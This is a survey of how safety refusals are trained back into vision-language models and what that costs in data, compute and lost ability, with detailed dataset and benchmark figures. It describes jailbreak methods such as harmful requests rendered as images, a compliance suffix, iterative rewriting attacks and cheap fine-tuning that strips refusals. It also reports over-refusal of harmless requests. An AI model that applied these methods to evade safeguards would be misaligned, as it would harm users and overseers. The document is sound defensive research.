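# What safety alignment of multimodal models costs in data, training and performance

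## How safety is trained into a vision-language model, and what is paid for it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to describe photographs, read scanned documents, answer questions about charts and operate software from screenshots. Most developers build one by joining an image encoder to an existing language model, which has usually already been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a weapon or run a fraud. The combined model often refuses less reliably than the language model did alone. Several methods can restore the refusals, but researchers disagree over which of them is worth the labelled data, the computing and the loss of ability.

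### The parts and the order of training

The image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a grid of numerical vectors. The language model, or backbone, cannot use those vectors directly, because it expects the vectors that stand for words. A small network between the two, the projector, makes the conversion. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set the pattern with LLaVA, an open model whose projector was a single matrix $W$:

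$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features for the image, and $H_v$ holds vectors of the same size as the backbone's word vectors. The backbone processes the vectors in $H_v$ in one sequence with the text, as if they were extra words. Newer models use the same design with refinements. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models with 2 to 235 billion parameters, in which a two-layer projector compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one vector.

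LLaVA's training had two stages. In the first, the developers froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, called visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the projector and the backbone on 158,000 questions and answers about images. GPT-4 wrote these from captions and object positions, without access to the images. Its successor, LLaVA-1.5, which much safety research uses, was trained on 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* that the first stage took about 6 hours and the second about 20 on eight A100 graphics processors. The total, roughly 208 processor-hours, is a useful baseline for judging how much compute any later safety training takes.

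Current training recipes are far larger. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the projector alone on about 67 billion tokens (words or pieces of words, and their image equivalents), then trained the whole model on about 2.1 trillion more. After that, they used supervised fine-tuning, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning.

Projector training leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, so text-only requests still go to exactly the same model that was trained to refuse harmful ones. It also needs little data. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the benefit levels off after a small number of samples, and concludes that this stage only moves image features into roughly the right region of the backbone's input space. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes attaching vision to backbones of up to 743 billion parameters by training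 only a projector of about 50 million parameters. Most developers still update the backbone, because joint training fits vision and language together more closely.

Another approach, native multimodal pre-training, trains the model on images while it is still learning language. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), this promises tighter integration but needs substantially more image-text data and can destabilise early training. A model built this way has no earlier text-only refusals for visual training to damage, so findings about such damage may not apply to it.

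### Why the refusals weaken

In almost all visual instruction tuning examples, the right response is to answer. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained language models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on harmless datasets and then gave them 330 harmful requests. Both models complied with more of them than before, and LLaVA's instruction data was one of the datasets that had this effect on Llama-2. The study suggests that the model may forget its earlier training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, measured the same weakening of safety in finished vision-language models. Whether visual training erases the refusals or only masks them is still disputed.

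An attacker can also move the dangerous words of a request from the text into an image, where refusals learned from text may not trigger.

### Four ways to train a model to refuse

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model requests paired with the answers it should give. When the requests are harmful and the answers are refusals, this is safety fine-tuning. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, write the objective as a sum of two losses:

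$$\min_\theta \; \ell_u(\theta; D_u) + \gamma \, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $D_u$ is a set of unsafe requests with safe answers, $D_r$ is a set of ordinary examples, and $\gamma \geq 0$ sets how much the ordinary examples count. In the supervised case both losses have the same form, the negative log-probability of the target answer $a$ given the image $v$ and the request $q$:

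$$\ell(\theta; D) = -\sum_{(v,q,a) \in D} \log p_\theta(a \mid v, q)$$

Training lowers this number by making each token of the target answers more probable. Developers often set the balance through the mix of examples instead of an explicit $\gamma$. For instance, Zong and colleagues combined about 3,000 safety examples with 5,000 ordinary ones.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed for such training. It keeps each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 128 adjusts about 1 million. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) uses rank 128, and its training runs take 3 to 4 hours for Qwen models and 5 to 6 for LLaVA models. LoRA changes how the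 weights are updated but not the training objective, so it can be combined with any of the training methods here.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same request, labeled to show which answer is better or safer. The developer first trains a reward model to predict those labels. The vision-language model then generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. This process requires keeping extra models in memory and generating a great deal of text during training.

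Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs but drops the reward model and the generation step. For a request $x$ (image included) with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model stays to that copy. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one by a wider margin than the frozen copy did. DPO removes much of RLHF's computing cost. It does nothing about the cost of the labels.

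### Five costs

Labelled data is the most visible expense. A person or a stronger model must write the safe answers or compare candidate answers. Zong and colleagues used GPT-4 with vision to write theirs, and say they stopped at 2,000 images because of its high price.

Training compute is the processor time that each safety training run takes. It is easy to compare with the 208 processor-hours that LLaVA-1.5's original training took.

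Some methods also add computation to every request. A guard model, a separate classifier that judges inputs or outputs and blocks the unsafe ones, has to run each time someone uses the system. Fine-tuning avoids this, as Qi and colleagues point out, because the fine-tuned model takes no longer to run than the original.

Upkeep is the work a developer must repeat after release, when a new attack appears, a new model version ships or a customer fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning can undo safety training cheaply. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with 10 training examples, for less than $0.20.

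Lost general performance is the hardest effect of safety training to measure. It includes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they look harmful, which benchmark averages can miss completely. When Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on safety data alone, its average on two visual question-answering tests barely changed (61.4 before, 61.6 after), but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions it answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%. For example, it refused to explain how to kill a Python process. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples raised the share to 80.8%, which is why the second term in the supervised objective matters so much, although the share remained below its original level.

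### How researchers score safety

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. A lower rate means a safer model. There are two common ways to decide what counts as answering.

String matching searches each response for stock refusal phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a typical version, which counts a response as a successful attack if it contains none of 30 refusal phrases, does not open with an error or block message, and is at least 10 characters long. The method is free and instant and gives the same result every time. But it miscounts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, and a response that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

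The alternative is to use another model to judge the response. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the response and a scoring guide, and asked for a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. Other researchers use a classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard. These judges consider the response's content, but they also make mistakes. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), human and model judgments about refusals differed in 8% of the tasks from some test sets. In one case, the tested model named a secret password while declining to reveal it, and the judge model classified this as a refusal.

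*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio, found that the judge's errors were mostly in the other direction. Of 500 responses, the judge marked 43 as unsafe that people considered safe, and missed only 3 that people considered unsafe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and went on to explain the danger or suggest a legitimate alternative. Safety fine-tuning often teaches models to refuse this way, so a judge that makes the same error would understate how much safer the training made them.

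The two approaches disagree partly because string matching checks whether the model declined, while a judge assesses, more or less, whether the output is harmful, and judges differ about that. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight evaluators over the same 1,040 responses from two text-only models under one automated attack. All eight agreed on 928 responses, but the other 112 were enough to reverse a comparison between the models. One classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator found almost no difference between the models. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. On one judge's 1-to-5 scale, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

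Zong and colleagues scored their vision-language models with both string matching and Llama Guard. For untreated LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate on requests hidden in images was 90.4% by string matching and 88.8% by Llama Guard. On plain unsafe text prompts, the rates were 26.5% and 11.0%. A fall from 90% to near zero would therefore show up under either evaluator, but a gap of a few points between two defences scored differently in different papers means very little.

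Six test sets recur in this research:

| Test set | What it contains | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 500 harmful questions rendered as pictures of text | Whether refusals hold when the request arrives as an image |
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with images that depict or spell out their subject | Whether a related image helps an attack |
| XSTest | 250 safe text prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones | Over-refusal, and refusal of plain harmful text |
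| MSSBench | The same request with a scene that makes it safe and one that makes it dangerous | Whether the model judges danger from the image |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images, across many subjects | General performance |
| ScienceQA | Multiple-choice school science questions | General performance |

### Which models the evidence covers

Most experiments use open models of about 7 to 13 billion parameters, most often LLaVA-1.5, because researchers can get the weights and afford to retrain them. Many of these models had no safety training for images when the experiments began. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) notes that most modern vision-language models already include some safety tuning, so a method that makes an unprotected model from 2023 safer may add less to a current one.

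*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models in several languages, found that attacks using pictures of text succeeded 31.5% of the time on Qwen3-VL, down from 43.6% on the older Qwen2-VL. When the picture mixed text with other imagery, the rate for Qwen3-VL was 35.6%. There is less evidence for audio than for images, and even less for video, so figures from image models on data, training and performance are only a rough guide for audio and video.

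There are five competing views on how a developer should make a vision-language model safe. One is that supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand well-chosen examples restores refusals at almost no expense. Builders of large preference datasets think so few examples teach the model too little, and would collect many more comparisons between answers. Advocates of guard models would leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier, which requires extra computation on every request. Supporters of adversarial training, which alters inputs during training to make the model fail, accept the additional computation because attackers will search for the same failures. The last group considers retraining an expensive way to change one behaviour, and would instead edit a few layers or steer the model's internal activations while it runs.

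## The case for a small curated safety dataset

The idea that a few thousand examples can restore refusals came from work on text-only models. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2024), Bianchi and colleagues showed that a small amount of safety data made a fine-tuned language model much safer. Zong and colleagues extended the idea to images with VLGuard, a training set of 2,000 images. They chose supervised fine-tuning over RLHF, which they considered hard to train and too dependent on human annotation. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) calls VLGuard the first supervised fine-tuning dataset designed for multimodal safety. VLGuard remains a common baseline. For example, *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, compares newer training methods against it.

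### What visual training removed

To measure the damage, Zong and colleagues sent the same text requests, without images, to several vision-language models and to the language models they were built on. Vicuna-7B complied with 9.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is built on it, complied with 26.5%. The loss was larger for MiniGPT-v2, which is built on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every plain request in AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, but MiniGPT-v2 complied with 19.0% of them.

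Some of the damage came from harmful material in the training data. Llama Guard flagged 247 of LLaVA's training samples, including sexual role-play and hateful remarks about religions. Zong and colleagues removed these samples and retrained LLaVA. The 7B model's compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, which recovered about a quarter of the lost refusals. The 13B model's compliance fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for its backbone. But XSTest has only 200 unsafe prompts, so the 13B model's improvement amounts to seven answers. On AdvBench, Llama Guard rated 9.4% of the cleaned 7B model's responses unsafe, compared with 6.9% for the original. Removing harmful data takes little effort, but it did not reliably restore refusals, so Zong and colleagues turned to training on refusals directly.

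### How GPT-4V wrote the dataset

The images came from five existing datasets: 900 photographs from a privacy dataset, 500 hateful memes, 300 pictures of harmful objects such as weapons, 200 deceptive advertisements and 100 political memes. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did nearly all the labelling and writing. Zong and colleagues used the same prompt for every image, instructing GPT-4V to first decide whether the image was harmful.

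If an image was harmful, GPT-4V assigned it a category and wrote one instruction about it, with a refusal that explained why. If the image was harmless, GPT-4V wrote an ordinary question with its answer, and a request that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, with a refusal. For a photograph of a woman watching a musician, the ordinary question asks what her expression suggests, and the forbidden request asks for personal details about the people in the picture.

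The training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones, according to the paper's main text (an appendix swaps the two figures). Each harmful image comes with one instruction, which the model should refuse, and each safe image comes with two, one acceptable and one that it should refuse. That makes about 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers, roughly two-thirds of them refusals. Because each safe image appears with both kinds of instruction, the model cannot learn from the image alone whether to refuse.

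The dataset received little human checking. One author reviewed 100 samples without seeing GPT-4's judgment of whether they were harmful, and agreed with it on 81. GPT-4 had passed 11 samples that the author considered harmful and flagged 8 that the author considered safe. The training still worked, although nearly a fifth of the dataset's harm labels are debatable if the same rate of disagreement holds throughout.

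### Two ways to train on it

In post-hoc fine-tuning, the developer takes a finished model and trains it for a few passes on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary examples drawn at random from the model's original training data. Full fine-tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B took less than one hour on two A100 GPUs, and LoRA was faster. Full fine-tuning therefore used under 2 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the 208 that LLaVA-1.5's original training took.

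Mixed fine-tuning adds VLGuard to the original data before visual instruction tuning begins. VLGuard makes up 0.3% of the data in LLaVA's second training stage, so it adds almost nothing to a run the developer had already planned. To use this method on an existing model, however, the developer would need the original data and would have to repeat that stage, which takes about 160 processor-hours for LLaVA-1.5. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) could apply only the post-hoc version to Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, because those models' training data was not available.

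Both versions made LLaVA-1.5-7B much safer:

| Share of requests answered | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep (harmful questions as pictures of text) | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
| VLGuard test set, harmful requests about safe images | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| VLGuard test set, harmful images | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| AdvBench with an added suffix | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 26.5% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
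| XSTest, harmless prompts (higher is better) | 91.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

The FigStep result is the strongest, because none of VLGuard's images came from that test set and Llama Guard also scored the trained models at 0%. The crude suffix attack in the fourth row, which tells the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's", still worked more than a tenth of the time after training.

The trained models refused more harmless questions than LLaVA had. But they were no more cautious than Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built on, which answered only 74.0% of those questions. On ordinary visual questions, the 7B model's average over ScienceQA and VizWiz, a set of real-world questions about images, rose from 61.4 to 62.8 after post-hoc training, while the 13B model's average fell from 64.6 to 64.2. Zong and colleagues therefore describe the loss of helpfulness as minimal, although VLGuard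 training did reduce some abilities in later tests of newer models.

### Why safety training needs ordinary examples

The 5,000 ordinary examples keep the model from refusing too much. With VLGuard alone, LLaVA refused more than half of the harmless XSTest questions. Adding the ordinary examples also raised compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts from 0% to 6.0%, but the difference on VLGuard's own test set was negligible.

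Training on VLGuard alone causes a lot of over-refusal, perhaps because refusals make up about two-thirds of VLGuard but only a quarter of the combined set. A model that sees mostly refusals can do well in training by refusing any request that looks slightly suspicious. The ordinary examples in the combined set penalise these needless refusals.

These examples don't have to come from the model's original training data, so a developer who lacks that data can still use the post-hoc method. When Zong and colleagues replaced the 5,000 LLaVA samples with 5,000 from Alpaca, a text-only instruction dataset, the model answered 81.1% of the harmless questions, about as many as with the LLaVA samples. It complied with 8.5% of unsafe prompts, which was slightly more.

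A more recent experiment on text-only models shows the same trade-off. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, trained a Llama 3.1 model separately on three sets of 2,400 examples. With safety examples alone, it refused 56% of harmless prompts on average in tests designed to provoke over-refusal. When half the examples were harmless requests that sounded dangerous, it refused 28%, and the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose only from 2% to 4%. With those harmless requests alone, that share was 27%. Unlike the ordinary samples used with VLGuard, these requests were deliberately difficult. One model rewrote each request until a safety classifier flagged it, and another checked that it was still harmless.

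### How many safety examples are enough

Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data, using 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 samples while keeping the ordinary data constant. A small number was enough to improve refusals of plain harmful instructions. Resistance to the suffix attack kept improving as they added more, and the model still answered most harmless XSTest questions. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for direct requests, but resisting even simple jailbreaks requires more.

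One possible explanation is that the backbone has already learned to refuse, and the training only has to restore that behavior. *SafeSteer* (2026), a text-only method that trains on just 100 samples, uses the model's existing refusals to guide the training. Its limitations section says the method would not work on a model that had never learned to refuse.

Zong and colleagues could not build a larger dataset because of GPT-4V's price, which they do not give. The cost has since become trivial, at least for text. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, to rewrite about 3,000 answers as refusals for roughly $0.70. That price does not include image processing.

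### How far the training carries over

In an experiment by Zong and colleagues, text-only safety data could not replace VLGuard because what the model learned from text did not carry over to images. They trained LLaVA on Bianchi and colleagues' text dataset, with the same 5,000 ordinary examples, and attack success on FigStep fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. The model still answered 85.1% of harmful requests about safe images, although it refused every plain text request in AdvBench and resisted the suffix attack slightly better than the VLGuard model did.

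Safety training carried over to a type of harm that was missing from the training data. Zong and colleagues trained a model on 500 safety images, then repeated the training with everything related to privacy removed from the set, adding 5,000 ordinary examples each time. The model trained without privacy examples still refused all the harmful privacy images in the test set. This is encouraging for a small dataset, which cannot cover every danger. It does not prove that the model understands privacy, because the model could have relied on broad cues. Later researchers found that models do learn shortcuts from VLGuard.

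Zong and colleagues also asked three people to compare answers from before and after training, without telling them which model wrote which. The comparison used 30 samples from each part of the test set. For harmful requests and images, the evaluators preferred the trained LLaVA models at least 90% of the time. For harmless requests, they preferred the trained models between 42% and 55% of the time. With so few samples, the results for harmless requests are consistent with either no change in quality or a modest loss.

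Stronger attacks worked much more often. One attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target complies, succeeded 62% of the time against the original LLaVA, 34% against the post-hoc version and 20% against the mixed version. Zong and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the model's weights and uses them to compute a disruptive image. Under this attack, 37.9% of the post-hoc model's outputs were toxic in some way, about the same as the original model's 39.0% with no attack. They present VLGuard as an initial layer of safety, meant to bring the model up to the standard of an aligned language model in ordinary use, and expect more sophisticated attacks to get through.

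### Choosing the examples

If a few thousand examples can do this much, fewer but better-chosen examples might do the same. Most research on selecting examples uses text-only models.

Pham and colleagues tested which examples best preserve safety when a developer fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions. Refusals of harmful requests helped more than safe answers to such requests or examples with harmless requests. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, selects only these refusals, and one version takes equal numbers from each category of harm. With 150 examples, this version reduced the average harm score to 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.48 for random selection and 2.37 for training without safety data. With 1,000 examples, it scored 0.53 and random selection scored 0.57, so careful selection is most useful when examples are scarce. Adding more examples also increased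 over-refusal.

The best examples may also depend on the model, because a refusal it already gives has little to teach it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, measure what each example would add. They run 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers through the model and average its internal signals for each group. At each layer $l$, a new request and answer $d$ receives a score $s^l(d)$, which is higher when its signals resemble the refusals more than the harmful answers. They then score each candidate request twice, once with the dataset's safe answer and once with the model's own answer, and average the difference over all $L$ layers:

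$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left[ s^l(d^{\text{safe}}) - s^l(d^{\text{orig}}) \right]$$

A high result means that the model's own answer is far from a refusal, so the example has something to correct.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on seven ordinary tasks, adding one safety example for every 100 task examples. With safety examples from BeaverTails, a large public dataset, their method of selecting examples gave an average attack success rate of 13.7%, compared with 27.9% for behaviour-aware sampling. Random selection gave 59.2%, while using no safety data gave 20.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result of random selection to noise in the dataset. With a different dataset, Aegis, random selection gave 7.5% and their method gave 4.3%. Selecting examples at random from a noisy dataset can therefore be worse than using no safety data, but careful selection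 helps less when the source dataset is good. Their method also requires a developer to generate and score the model's answers again for each new model.

Li and colleagues select for variety instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal signals into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable subjects such as fraud or biological weapons. Their procedure picks the prompts that add the most new safety-related features per word, so that long, repetitive prompts do not dominate. The resulting 2,400 examples, half of which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness than the 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak. Training took 0.99 processor-hours, compared with 289.2 for WildJailbreak. A 19,000-example dataset made the same Llama 3.1 model safer, with 2% unsafe answers compared with 4% for the small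 set, but the model also refused 49% of the harmless test prompts, compared with 28% for the small set.

A small training set can still take a lot of work to produce. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reduced about 41,000 harmful requests to 1,000 examples for models that reason step by step before answering. Training an 8B model on these took 45 minutes on eight A5000 processors. Across five models, safety improved by 40% on average, while reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. But another model had to write reasoning and answers for all 41,000 requests before GPT-4o could grade them and discard most. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) selected 700 examples from a 40,000-example text dataset and matched the safety achieved with the full set.

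There is less evidence about which examples matter for images. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained MiniGPT-4-13B with VLGuard's mix of 3,000 safety and 5,000 ordinary examples, and found it less safe and less helpful than the same model trained on a newer dataset. *PRISM* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. It removed one type of example at a time: harmful text, harmful images, and combinations of text and image that are unsafe together. Safety fell most when the combinations were removed. VLGuard's design covers harmful images and harmful requests about safe images, but not harmless questions that become dangerous only because of the accompanying image.

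## The case for large human preference datasets

Supervised safety training gives the model one correct answer to each harmful request. Supporters of preference training consider this too crude, because two safe answers can differ widely in quality, and so can two unsafe ones. Comparing answers captures these differences. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores safety from −3 to 3. A bare refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher only if it explains the danger or suggests a safer alternative. However, training seems to need tens of thousands of comparisons, and a person or another model has to judge each one.

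### How a comparison becomes a training signal

In one example from Ji and colleagues, a picture shows a person at a laptop surrounded by padlocks, and the user asks how to get past the security measures in it. Before preference training, the model named phishing, malware and software vulnerabilities, then added that such attacks are illegal. Afterwards, it described no attacks and gave advice on passwords, two-factor authentication and software updates. The judge rated the second answer both safer and more helpful. The table adds a third possible answer, a one-sentence refusal:

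| Answer | Helpfulness (0 to 3) | Safety (−3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Names attack methods, adds a warning | 1 | −1 |
| Refuses in one sentence | 0 | 0 |
| Gives advice on strengthening security | 2 | 1 |

The refusal's two zeros come from the scoring rubric, and the other scores are illustrative. The security advice scores highest on both scales. Choosing between naming the attacks and refusing is harder, because naming them is more helpful and refusing is safer. An annotator who can give only one label has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and not all annotators will weigh them the same way.

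The reward model learns from such labels to give each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $R(x,y)$. For each pair with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the answer that names the attacks is labelled more helpful than the refusal. If the reward model scores those answers 1 and 0, the loss is 0.31. If it scores them 0 and 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

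Reinforcement learning then adjusts the vision-language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The second term penalises drift. The reward model is an imperfect approximation of what people prefer, as *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) points out, so without the penalty a model could learn to write answers that score well but are no better. The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

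DPO avoids the reward model, but it gives a narrow preference the same weight as an overwhelming one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *MM-RLHF*, restore the difference by scoring both answers with a reward model and using the gap $\delta$ between the scores to set DPO's strength:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0 \big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the ordinary setting, $w$ limits the increase, and $k$ controls how quickly the increase grows with the gap. Clear preferences influence the model more than narrow ones. The developer must train a reward model, but the vision-language model still does not have to generate answers during training.

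### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

Ji and colleagues give each pair two labels, so nobody has to trade helpfulness against safety while labelling. The helpfulness labels train the reward model. The safety labels train a second network, the cost model, which should give harmful answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. For a more harmful answer $y_h$ and a safer answer $y_s$, its loss is

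$$-\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_s)\big) - k\big[\log \sigma(s_h C(x,y_h)) + \log \sigma(s_s C(x,y_s))\big]$$

The signs $s_h$ and $s_s$ are +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe, and $k$ here weights the second part of the loss. The first part ranks the two answers. The second puts each answer's score on the correct side of zero, which ranking alone cannot do because both answers in a pair may be harmful.

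Training then seeks the most helpful answers that stay within a safety limit:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \leq 0$$

To solve this, Ji and colleagues turn the limit into an adjustable penalty $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big]$$

$J_R$ and $J_C$ are the average reward and average cost of the model's answers. If cost is the negative of the safety score, the table's scores make naming the attacks worth $1 - \lambda$ and refusing worth 0. Training therefore favours naming the attacks over refusing when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and refusing when $\lambda$ is 2. The security advice is worth $2 + \lambda$, which is the highest of the three at both values.

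The penalty rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once the model complies. With images, ordinary updates to $\lambda$ could make the model collapse, so Ji and colleagues capped $\lambda$. When they fixed it in advance, the results depended heavily on its value, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. To preserve the model's abilities, they also trained on ordinary instruction data alongside the preferences, much as VLGuard did.

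The formula requires every answer to satisfy the limit, but the training procedure tracks a moving average of the cost. A few harmful answers can therefore get through if enough of the others are very safe.

### How the datasets were made

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated most of the work. They searched LAION-5B, a public collection of web images, for pictures related to 53 kinds of harm. Google's Gemini models wrote three requests for each image, and the researchers used a jailbreak prompt to get the more difficult ones. Twelve models answered every request, producing more than a million answers for the training set alone.

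GPT-4V then compared two answers to each request, drawn from models with different safety records. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers kept the pair only if the verdicts matched. Gemini decided the cases that GPT-4V declined to judge. The preferred answers are not necessarily safe. A safety classifier rated 11.7% of them unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

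Ji and colleagues built their own dataset, BeaverTails-V, partly because SPA-VL's images added little to the danger of its requests. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of SPA-VL's requests without the images and 10.8% with them. For BeaverTails-V, the figures were 3.6% and 27.6%. BeaverTails-V's images came from the Yandex search engine, and another model wrote eight requests for each. Experts graded the images as safe or showing minor, moderate or severe harm. GPT-4o appears to have compared the answers, since the paper justifies the labelling by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators. If so, much of the feedback came from a model, although the method's name refers to human feedback.

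MM-RLHF uses human comparisons of model answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, mainly at the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several research institutes, reduced 10 million examples to 29,997 varied requests, of which only 1,999 concern safety. Four strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each image request. Annotators scored every answer for helpfulness, accuracy about the image and ethics, then ranked the answers and explained the ranking. A ranking of four answers yields up to six pairs, so the work produced far more pairs than requests. If all the answers were equally bad, annotators wrote a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added errors to one so that there was still something to compare.

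| | SPA-VL | BeaverTails-V | MM-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,788 pairs; 31,894 training images | About 32,000 requests, each with a pair of answers | More than 120,000 pairs from 29,997 requests |
| Who compared the answers | GPT-4V, sometimes Gemini | Apparently GPT-4o | More than 50 annotators and 8 experts, over two months |
| Check on the labels | 94% to 98% agreement with people | No agreement rate reported | Expert review, with poor samples labelled again |
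| Processors | 8 A100s | Not reported | 32 H800s |

### What preference training achieved

Training on SPA-VL made LLaVA-1.5-7B much safer. DPO on about 30,000 preference pairs cut the average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to 0.6%. It also cut the success rate of the suffix attack from 99.8% to zero, whereas that attack still worked more than a tenth of the time after VLGuard training. PPO on about 90,000 pairs brought the rates to 0.5% on MM-SafetyBench and 2.1% on the suffix attack.

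The comparison with VLGuard is less clear than it appears from these figures, because the two studies report very different results for the model before safety training. In Zong and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard rated 6.9% of the model's answers to plain AdvBench requests unsafe, while Zhang, Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 98.1%. They checked their AdvBench judgments against people's and found over 99% agreement, so faulty judging probably doesn't explain the difference. The two groups may have prompted the model differently.

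Replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which is less expensive, lost much of the safety benefit. After DPO on 30,000 pairs with LoRA, MM-SafetyBench attacks succeeded 9.8% of the time, and after PPO with LoRA, the suffix attack still succeeded 85.0% of the time. The LoRA runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, so LoRA may not account for the whole gap, but developers cannot assume that it will improve safety as much as full fine-tuning.

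General ability fell slightly on most tests. On POPE, which checks whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 85.9 before training, 80.3 after DPO on 90,000 pairs and 82.1 after PPO. Its score for reading text in images fell from 46.1 to 43.6 with DPO and 44.6 with PPO. VizWiz rose by more than three points with both methods. Zong and colleagues averaged ScienceQA and VizWiz, and on those two tests alone both methods would have appeared to improve the model. The helpfulness tests used by Zhang, Chen and colleagues do not measure over-refusal.

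Ji and colleagues report win rates: the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's, so 50% means no change. On BeaverTails-V, they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B in several ways:

| Labels used | Method | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | DPO | 23.5% |
| Safety only | DPO | 79.3% |
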